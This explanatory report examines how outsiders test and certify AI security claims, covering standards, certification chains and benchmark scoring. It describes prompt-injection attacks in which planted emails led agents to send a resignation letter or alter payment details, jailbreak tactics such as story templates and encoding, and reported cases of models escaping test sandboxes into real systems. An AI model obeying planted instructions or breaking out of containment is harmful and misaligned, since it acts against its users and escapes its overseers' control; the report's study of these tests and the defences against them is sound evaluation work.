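# Independent Evaluation and Certification of AI Security Claims

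## Security claims and the ways outsiders check them

A security claim is a developer's statement that its artificial intelligence (AI) system, its safeguards or its own infrastructure withstands a stated kind of attack or misuse. Companies claim, for example, that a chatbot will refuse to help with a cyberattack, or that nobody can steal the model behind it. In an independent evaluation, someone outside the company tests the claim. Certification adds an outsider's formal statement that something meets a named standard.

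Independent evaluation and certification are routine in other industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, and that this gap becomes harder to defend as the systems grow more capable.

A company that sells an email agent, a program built on a language model that reads, summarises and answers a customer's mail, might claim that its agent ignores instructions hidden in messages. It has reason to make this claim because the model receives the customer's request and the text of the emails as one stream of words, so a sentence that a stranger put in an email can work as a command. This attack is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

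OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, treated it as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf. Criminals have also begun to plant instructions for AI assistants in emails. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with a lure for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's AI assistant. In one invoice email, the hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did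 not say how common such emails are.

Nobody can check the company's claim as worded, because it doesn't specify which instructions the agent ignores, how they are hidden, how many attempts the attacker gets, or which version of the agent it covers. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so an unqualified claim that an agent "ignores" hidden instructions is probably false of any agent on sale. A checkable claim would include numbers. For example, it could state that attackers who may revise their emails after each failure succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts on a stated set of tasks. Even then, if each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

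### Four kinds of claim

The email agent's maker claims that its agent resists hijacking. Developers also claim that their safeguards resist jailbreaks, that their model weights and company systems are secure, and that their test environments keep models from escaping. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it supported its claim of jailbreak resistance with several results. An external bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner had sent the model harmful single-turn cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute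 (UK AISI), a government body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The UK result should probably count for more than the bounty's hours, because the value of those hours depends on how skilled the testers were. The partner's test used public techniques, which are the ones a developer has had the best chance to block.

The definition of a jailbreak also matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced one shortly after the launch and that Anthropic replied it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has written that no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a rubric with four axes: how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how broad that gain is, how easily the attacker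 can weaponize the jailbreak, and how easily others can discover it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, had proposed a severity rating modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

Evaluators can also estimate how much an attack would cost, which is more useful to a buyer than a report that no jailbreak was found. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300.

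Testing whether an agent can be hijacked requires running it. Testers give the agent an ordinary task, plant hostile instructions in the material it will read, and count how often it carries them out. A low count is stronger evidence of security when the attacks are better. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a language model to write the attacks. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator runs the target agent on it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises the injection before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show those reasoning traces to outside users, and considers access to them an advantage over outside attackers. Outside evaluators also lack this access, and may find fewer vulnerabilities for that reason alone.

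Developers can also word hijacking claims so that they are true but give a buyer little information. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. This claim compares the model with an older product on tests that Anthropic selected. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it adds in production, so the results describe the model more than the service a customer would use.

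To judge whether a thief could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, an outsider needs to see who has access to them, how the company stores and moves the files, what it logs, and whether hired attackers can get in. Prompting the model can't show this. Brundage and colleagues list information security, including theft of a model or of user data, among four categories of risk that an auditor should cover, and they want auditors to have governance records and staff interviews as well as technical access. Security specialists have run such checks on ordinary computer systems for decades, so these claims are the easiest to fit into existing certification.

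Containment claims concern whether a model can get out of the environment it runs in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists them separately from weight security, which mostly concerns keeping people out. Developers measure hacking skill by letting a model attack dummy targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

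Anthropic found its incidents by looking back, so a developer's statement that it knows of no escape is weak evidence unless someone has searched the logs. Stronger evidence would combine a network inspection before the test, deliberate attempts to break out, and a log review afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still includes sandboxes in the company's approach. The company now adds monitoring and limits on internet access, and concedes that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets a longer-term aim of writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

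### The vocabulary of checking

People in AI use words like "audit" and "certified" loosely. The most settled definitions are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish most international technical standards. The table applies the main terms to the email agent.

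| Term | Meaning | For the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testing a model or system to measure what it does | A laboratory plants instructions in 5,000 emails and counts how many the agent obeys |
| Verification | Confirming that a specific claim is true | An outsider reruns the company's test and compares the result with the published figure |
| Audit | A structured check of claims, records and practices against stated criteria | An auditor checks whether the company tested every new version before release, as its policy requires |
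| Certification | A formal statement by a third party that something meets a named standard | A certifier states that a named version meets a named standard for resisting hijacking |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial | A separate body examines the certifier |

ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. For example, an outsider can verify that an AI agent resisted 99% of test emails last March. The customer wants to know how the agent will handle attacks nobody has written yet, in the customer's own mailbox next year. That is a matter for validation and is much harder to settle. A certificate alone does not settle it. A certificate covers a defined scope, requires repeated checks, called surveillance, to stay valid, and carries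 no legal guarantee.

The same vocabulary classifies checkers by their relation to the thing they check. A first party provides it, as when an AI agent's maker tests its own agent. A second party has a user's interest in it, like a bank that tests the agent before buying it. A third party, such as an unconnected laboratory, is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO/IEC still count an outside body's work as first-party if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. A developer that brings in contractors, directs their attacks and owns their report has therefore done a first-party test.

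Brundage and colleagues use some of these words differently. They use evaluation to include analysis of the organisation that runs a model as well as the model itself, and the frontier audits they propose depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. An outsider who tests only the public version of the email agent has done an evaluation, but not the kind of audit they propose.

### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

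ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security, and it shows how these roles fit together in an established field. ISO and IEC publish the standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation identifies and controls risks to its information. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so a company cannot accurately call itself "certified by ISO".

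A certification body then audits the company against the standard and issues a certificate if the company meets the requirements. An accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certifier must itself satisfy ISO/IEC 27006, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO 19011, according to ISO27001security, a reference site on this family of standards. An accreditation body checks that it does. According to ISO, this is usually the national accreditation body in the country where the certifier issues the certificate. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the national bodies and has taken over the roles of two older international forums.

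A buyer who never sees the company's server room can still check its certificate. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that the buyer can look the certificate up in CertSearch, a public database that holds only accredited certificates, or ask the certifier or accreditation body directly. The buyer does not need to audit the company or the certifier, so long as it trusts the accreditation body and reads the certificate's scope.

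Accreditation is voluntary for certifiers, and ISO notes that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one, so buyers have to judge its quality themselves. It is also easy to misread what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still sell an email agent that sends a customer's resignation without permission.

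### What developers want from third parties

Frontier models have no comparable chain, and developers describe outside assessment in other terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), the fullest account from the developers' side, lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation as the three functions of such assessment.

In confirmation, the outsider works within the developer's framework and examines how the developer ran its assessments and "whether their conclusions are well-supported". For the email agent, an assessor might rerun the company's test with the same emails and scoring. This can expose coding errors or a result that disappears when a few words of the prompt change. But the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that these are often hard to get.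 An assessor can also review the test's design without rerunning it, for instance by checking whether the planted instructions resemble those that criminals send. This can reveal a badly chosen test but will miss bugs in how the developer ran it.

The broadest kind of confirmation is a review of the whole argument, from test results to the decision to release. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that such reviewers find, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence and being overconfident that attackers will not try simple techniques. Both are risks for any claim that rests on a bug bounty nobody won. However, the reviewers work from documents that describe a safeguard's intended design, which may differ from the one in operation.

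The Forum uses "robustness" to mean robustness of the evidence. Assessors test the claim with "methods developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor", including attempts to get round the safeguards as a malicious user would. This is the function that can most directly prove a developer wrong, because an error in the developer's own test does not carry over into the assessor's.

Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's staff or skills, for example by bringing in phishing specialists to help design email tests. The Frontier Model Forum says such work is "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model", and where the developer controls it, it would count as first-party work under ISO/IEC's vocabulary. A reader told only that "third parties took part in testing" therefore cannot know whether anyone independent checked anything.

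The Forum writes for developers. It says that outside assessments complement rather than replace internal processes, that developers engage assessors "where appropriate", and that a good assessment ends in recommendations that inform the developer's decisions. Brundage and colleagues start from the people who have to rely on the results, including customers, insurers, investors and governments, so they ask for published conclusions and a stated level of confidence in each audit. The two accounts overlap on methods but differ on whom the assessor works for, which affects who chooses the assessor, who pays and who may publish.

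### Who fills which role in AI

Standards bodies such as ISO write requirements for AI, as they do in other fields, and leave others to apply them. Certifiers have long audited company security, and some newer schemes extend this practice to AI systems. Technical standards for testing frontier models are lacking. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that without them, assessors design and analyse their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

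Government institutes, mainly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release but do not issue certificates. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. Most writers on AI call these institutes third parties, but that label is less clear under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, which lists regulators and government purchasing bodies as examples of second parties. An institute has a buyer's interest as well as a public one if it tests a model partly so that its own government can use it.

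Private evaluators often do several jobs at once. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company's researchers write the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules), run new models on them and publish every result. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. FAR.AI likewise proposed a minimum standard for safeguards and, at the same time, launched a leaderboard that measures against it. Gray Swan reports the chance that safeguards break within one attempt, while FAR.AI reports the cost of breaking them reliably, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

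The main institution AI lacks is an accreditation body, which would tell buyers whether Gray Swan, FAR.AI or a newcomer is competent to test an email agent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

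## The standards an AI system can be judged against

Even an accredited laboratory would need written criteria to judge the email agent against, and standards supply them. A standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes requirements, definitions or methods, usually after the people affected have negotiated the wording.

### How a standard is made

In February 2026, the European Commission described the EU's procedure for setting standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. The Ombudsman had sent it questions after a campaign group complained about the procedure. The process begins when the Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission sent a request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The two organisations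 have run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, since June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Commission officials attend and advise but have no vote.

Once the committee has a draft, national members and other interested parties comment on it in a public enquiry. The committee works through the comments, and the members hold a formal vote. If the European Commission finds that the finished text accurately reflects the law, it submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the part of the law that the standard covers.

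Work on the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act began in October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The draft reached public enquiry in May 2026. ETSI was quicker with a separate set of security requirements, which it published as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard that December. ETSI had a head start because its text grew out of a public consultation on a British code of practice, as Cadzow noted in workshop slides.

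By late 2025 JTC 21 was so far behind schedule that its parent organisations changed the rules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the organisations first postponed any new project the Commission had not requested, then decided to skip the formal vote on key standards if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that in such cases the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. A standard could therefore be published with a weak test that an expert had pointed out during the enquiry.

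ISO and IEC also develop standards by consensus among national bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, writes its own guidelines after public comment, and companies follow them voluntarily.

### Process, property and measurement

Standards relevant to AI security include management standards, technical requirements and test methods. A management standard covers how a company runs itself. It might require the email agent's maker to assess its risks every year, name a responsible manager and keep records. A technical requirement covers the product. It might require that the agent be unable to change payment details without the user's approval, or that fewer than 1% of hijacking attempts succeed. A test method specifies how to measure such a property, including which tasks the agent gets, where testers hide the malicious instructions, how often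 they may revise them, and what counts as a successful hijacking.

As with ISO/IEC 27001, the maker can pass a management audit and still sell an agent that a planted email can hijack. Its staff may have identified hijacking as a risk, accepted it and scheduled the next review, and the audit does not test what the agent does with the email. The management system may help indirectly, since a company that has to retest after every update is more likely to notice when one makes the agent easier to hijack. Only a technical requirement and a test method directly address whether the attack works.

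The limit and the test method also depend on each other. One laboratory might send an agent 1,000 published injections and find that 5 succeed, while another lets its attackers revise their emails and finds that 200 out of 1,000 succeed. Under a 1% limit, the same agent would pass in the first laboratory and fail in the second. Neither laboratory would have made a mistake, because the limit didn't specify a test method.

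The Commission makes similar distinctions when it reviews draft standards for the AI Act. Its checklist includes reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that apply to a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources.

### Management standards

Management standards are the most developed. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and companies can already obtain certificates against it. Like other ISO management standards, it requires internal audits at planned intervals. An assessor can pass or fail a company on this requirement by asking for the audit schedule and reports.

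ISO/IEC 42001 won't satisfy the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, and the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this because it understands "risk" differently and its management system has different overall objectives. CEN and CENELEC have written a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. In February, no standard for the Act had that status.

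### Technical requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the most complete published set of AI-specific security requirements among the documents discussed here. The April 2025 version had 13 principles and 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Commission did not request this standard for the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

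ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table applies five of its provisions to the email agent.

| Provision, paraphrased | Force | Could an assessor return pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Shall | Yes, by looking for it on the company's website |
| Grant the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function | Shall | Largely, by comparing the agent's permissions with its tasks |
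| Test every released model and system as part of a security assessment | Shall | Yes on whether a test took place, but ETSI sets no score to reach |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should | An assessor can check it, but a company can ignore it and still conform |
| Design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Shall | No, since ETSI specifies no attack, number of attempts or success rate |

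The last provision matters most to a buyer of the email agent, and it is the hardest to apply. Every agent fails a strict reading of it, because some attack will eventually work, but any agent with a filter passes a loose one. ETSI recognises elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The standard's companion document, TS 104 216, gives assessors guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions.

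The permissions rule is more useful. It would stop an agent that only summarises email from sending any, but it would not have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's test, because an agent that writes out-of-office replies needs permission to send email.

NIST approaches technical requirements through control overlays, which adapt a general catalogue of security measures to one kind of system. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays for AI based on SP 800-53, its catalogue for information systems of all kinds. One control in the catalogue is least privilege, which limits each user and program to the access that its task requires. An assessor can pass or fail the email agent on this control, much as under ETSI's rule. A pass would show that the control is in place, but not how often a planted email still works within the agent's remaining permissions.

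The European text with the most legal weight would be the cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The enquiry draft is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as screening job applicants. An ordinary email agent would probably fall outside it, though the draft also allows the standard to be used for other systems.

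The draft includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. It defines indirect prompt injection and has a chapter on testing, with sections on red teaming and on how much testers should assume an attacker knows. According to its scope statement, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure works. However, the section on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. A section that short seems unlikely to set a tolerable attack success rate for every kind of high-risk system, so companies will probably have to set many of these rates themselves.

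Compliance with one of the draft's principles could be difficult to assess. Where a specific security technique is "not reasonably attainable", a company can use another measure if it can justify this in its technical documentation. An assessor could fail a company that has written no justification, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether a written one is good enough. Some flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

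Public comment on the draft standard prEN 18282 ran until 15 July 2026 in Germany, where DIN sold copies from €149.80. An undated list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows prEN 18282 as still under development and EN 18286 as published. CEN-CENELEC warn on the draft's cover that it may change and should not be called a European Standard, so a product that a company advertised as conforming to the draft in 2026 might not conform to the final version.

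The delay has already affected the law. ETUC reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Vocabularies and test methods

Testers need shared names for attacks before they can share methods. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, names both the attacks and the measures against them. The current edition is AI 100-2e2025. It is a reference work and sets no requirements, so the email agent cannot pass or fail it. A laboratory can use it to state that its test covered indirect prompt injection and left out data poisoning, which makes the report easier to compare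 with others. Vocabularies also go out of date, and ETSI's standard of December 2025 still lists the 2023 edition among its references.

ISO/IEC 27090 is a guidance document on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft international standard in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC cited it and adapted its definition of data poisoning, an attack that manipulates a model's training data. An assessor could use that definition to classify an attack, but not as a requirement that a product could fail.

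The US government has started by asking how to measure the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which CAISI issued on 8 January, invited developers, companies that use agents and security researchers to comment by 9 March. It covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as those that send email, and excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

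CAISI asked which threats are unique to agents, which defences work and how mature they are, and how to limit and monitor the environments where agents act. Its two priority questions about assessment were how to find vulnerabilities during development and how to assess a particular agent, including what information would help, given that not every threat applies to every system. CAISI also asked what documentation a model's developer should give to a company that builds an agent on the model, and which disclosures could create vulnerabilities. The maker of an email agent, for example, usually buys its model from another company, so it may not know what that company tested.

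Another question was how much a defence's effectiveness varies with the model's capability, the surrounding software and the tools the agent can use. If effectiveness varies a lot, a test result for the email agent with read-only access is weak evidence for certifying the same agent with permission to pay invoices.

The request's clearest outcome so far is its role in the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched in February, before comments had closed. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the request as a way to "shape the Initiative". The programme has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security evaluations and on how agents prove their identity. NIST commits to producing "voluntary guidelines" to inform standards that industry would still have to write. Nothing in the programme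 is a requirement that an assessor could apply to an agent.

The government also seems to be leaving test methods until later. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted NIST to concentrate on standards and measurements and to look at standardising evaluations later. There is a reasonable technical argument for waiting. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations have to keep evolving because real attackers adapt to each target and defence. If a standard listed particular hostile emails, developers could train against them, and the results would soon overstate the agent's real security. But a test method can also fix the number of attempts, how freely attackers can revise their attacks and how successes are counted, none of which has to change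 with every new attack.

### Speed and industry influence

Critics of consensus standards argue that they are too slow for AI. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing, lists "limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software" among the problems with the EU's standardisation law, which the Commission has proposed to replace. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays in JTC 21 and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

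The objection to slow drafting applies more strongly to some texts than to others. Slow drafting is tolerable for a rule that an agent should hold only the permissions it needs, which would have made sense ten years ago and will probably still make sense in ten years. But a set of test attacks can lose its value within months, so if drafting is slow, it may be nearly useless by the time it is published.

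The other complaint is that companies write the rules they will have to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group behind the Ombudsman case, called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted working documents and experts' affiliations made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

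That survey is weak evidence of balance. The Commission holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. An expert classed as "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. The number of experts also doesn't show how much time each can spend on drafting. The trade union confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

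Developers have an obvious reason to prefer a rule that requires them to have a process over one that requires fewer than 1% of attacks to succeed. Outsiders can't easily establish whether companies pushed the European drafts in that direction, because the working documents are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations work. Both outcomes seem fair, because the Commission followed the rules, but the rules let experts shape texts with legal effect without telling the public whom they work for.

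Defenders of the system reply that certifiers and courts can act only on an agreed text. To refuse a certificate, a certifier has to point to a requirement that the agent failed, not just an impression that it is unsafe, and a company that disagrees has to be able to read that requirement. Harmonised standards are linked directly to the courts in Europe, where the Court of Justice has treated them as part of EU law since its *James Elliott Construction* judgment of 2016. In 2024 it ruled that the public has a right of access to them.

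Judging an AI system requires a written text to judge it against, but consensus standards are not the only candidates. The AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" where standards fall short, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. A buyer could also write FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards into a contract, which a court could enforce. Such private texts don't provide the presumption of conformity, which is a large part of what companies want from a standard.

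The agreed standard also doesn't have to contain everything in one document. It could set the parts that change slowly, such as how many attempts the attackers get, how skilled they must be and what success rate counts as a failure, and leave the attacks to accredited laboratories that update them continually. The email agent's maker would then know in advance the limit on successful attacks, but not which emails the laboratory would use.

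## How shared security benchmarks are built and scored

A shared benchmark specifies details that a loosely worded standard leaves open, such as which attacks to run and what counts as a success, so buyers can compare rival products on the same test. But every part of a benchmark depends on somebody's judgement, and a flaw in one part can change a score more than a better safeguard would.

AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 is a useful benchmark to study because its makers published most of the details of how it works, including its faults. MLCommons, a non-profit with board members from companies and universities, released it as a draft in October 2025.

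### From a harmful request to a grade

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of 12 hazards, or kinds of harmful answer, including help with violent crime, hate, privacy violations and unsafe specialised advice. It then takes 1,200 "seed" prompts, spread across the hazards, from a public set. Some seeds imitate a naive user and others a user who knows the subject.

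An attack generator rewrites every seed with every tactic in its collection. One kind of tactic wraps the request in a template, such as a story about a film director who needs a realistic scene. Another encodes the request or translates it into a language that safety training has covered poorly. The draft leaves out attacks that use heavy computation to search for a working prompt.

The team tested 39 text models and five that also accept images. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The team worked from the top 100 such models in a public ranking and skipped any that failed to run, so the averages describe a convenience sample that excludes closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

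Each system answers the plain seeds first, then the rewritten ones. A language model grader reads each answer alongside the original seed and labels the answer violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating answers is the system's safety score. MLCommons calls the drop in score between the two rounds the Resilience Gap.

On average, the text systems scored 79.89% on the plain seeds and 60.07% under attack. This is a fall of 19.81 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original score, though the white paper calls it a 19.81% reduction. The image systems fell by 25.27 points, from 83.25% to 57.98%. That larger figure deserves less weight because it comes from five systems and two tactics, and one of the tactics worked every time on one system and never on another.

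The benchmark also converts scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, none of the 39 text systems was graded above Good, and 35 of them dropped in grade, 29 by one step and six by two.

The attack score is an average over all tactics, which suits a developer tracking its own progress better than a buyer worried about attackers. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tactics, and a system fails against one every time but always resists the other 19. It would score 95%, but an attacker who knew the right tactic would always succeed. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their grades do not measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. They also found that the result depends heavily on which tactics the benchmark includes. The two strongest had a large effect, while the weakest did almost nothing except make the average look safer.

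### What the grader's errors do to the score

To choose a grader, the MLCommons team tested five candidates on 921 items with known correct labels. It also applied the attack techniques to these items. The chosen grader had a "false non-violating" rate of 17.1% and a "false violating" rate of 29.7%. MLCommons calls these the false safe and false unsafe rates in its public explanation and considers them unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

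The effect of these errors depends on the denominators of the error rates. The white paper defines a false-safe outcome as a violating answer that the grader judges non-violating, but it does not state the denominators. They can be inferred from its figures for the losing candidates. One had a false non-violating rate of 84.8% and another had a false violating rate of 75.9%. If these were shares of all 921 items, more than four fifths of the set would have to be unsafe and more than three quarters of it safe, which is impossible. The 17.1% rate must therefore be a share of the unsafe answers, and the 29.7% rate a share of the safe ones.

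The share of answers that the grader reports as unsafe is then

measured rate = 0.829 × true rate + 0.297 × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe. The grader catches 83 of the unsafe answers but also flags 267 of the 900 safe ones. The report therefore shows 350 unsafe answers, so a true rate of 10% appears as 35%, and about three quarters of the reported violations are false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 5%, the measured rate falls only to 32.4%. A system that gave no unsafe answers would still have a measured rate of 29.7%.

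The published results don't fit that last number. On the plain seeds, the average system's measured unsafe rate was 20.1%, below the supposed minimum of 29.7%. The grader must therefore raise fewer false alarms on answers to ordinary prompts than on the attacked items in its own test. Part of the drop measured by the Resilience Gap could then come from the grader making more mistakes on answers to strange prompts.

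A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the published error rates hold under attack, the average measured unsafe rate of 39.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 19%. If the grader made no errors on the plain seeds, the true rate there would be 20%, and the gap would disappear. A more realistic guess is that its error rates on the plain seeds match those MLCommons measured for its image-and-text grader on unattacked prompts, 5.5% and 9.0%. The true rate would then rise from about 13% on the plain seeds to 19% under attack, a gap of six points instead of twenty. Neither calculation shows that the attacks failed, but because the real error rates are unknown, the headline figure of 19.81 points is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

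### Grading against a reference system

Goel and colleagues knew the grader was weak and relied on the grading method to compensate. A system's grade depends mostly on how its measured unsafe rate compares with that of a reference system, a small open-weight model that performs well at ordinary tasks. A system is Very Good at up to 0.5 times the reference's rate, Good at up to 1.5 times, Fair at up to 3 times, and Poor above that. Only Excellent has an absolute limit, of 0.1% unsafe answers.

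Dividing by the reference keeps an overly strict grader from rating every system Poor, because the grader is also too strict with the reference. The systems also stay in the right order. But false alarms push their scores closer together, and the division does not correct this. The table assumes a reference with a true unsafe rate of 10% and applies the published error rates to every system.

| True unsafe rate | Measured rate | Measured multiple of the reference | Grade deserved | Grade given |
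|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.7% | 0.85 | Excellent | Good |
| 10% (the reference) | 35.0% | 1.00 | Good | Good |
| 20% | 40.3% | 1.15 | Fair | Good |
| 40% | 51.0% | 1.46 | Poor | Good |

A perfect system and one four times as unsafe as the reference would get the same grade.

The method also assumes that the grader makes the same errors on every system, but the results contradict this. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows one scale for both rounds, on which Good ends at 23.1% measured unsafe answers. The published grade changes imply that at least two systems earned a Good under attack, which puts their measured rates below the 29.7% that the grader's average false-alarm rate would produce. The grader must therefore have raised fewer false alarms than average on those systems. It may recognise short, plain refusals more reliably than long, cautious answers. If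 so, a system could improve its grade by changing its style.

A buyer also cannot tell from a relative grade how safe a system is. The cut-offs on the results page imply that the grader judged about 15% of the reference model's answers unsafe, so "Good" means about as safe as that model.

### The version that followed

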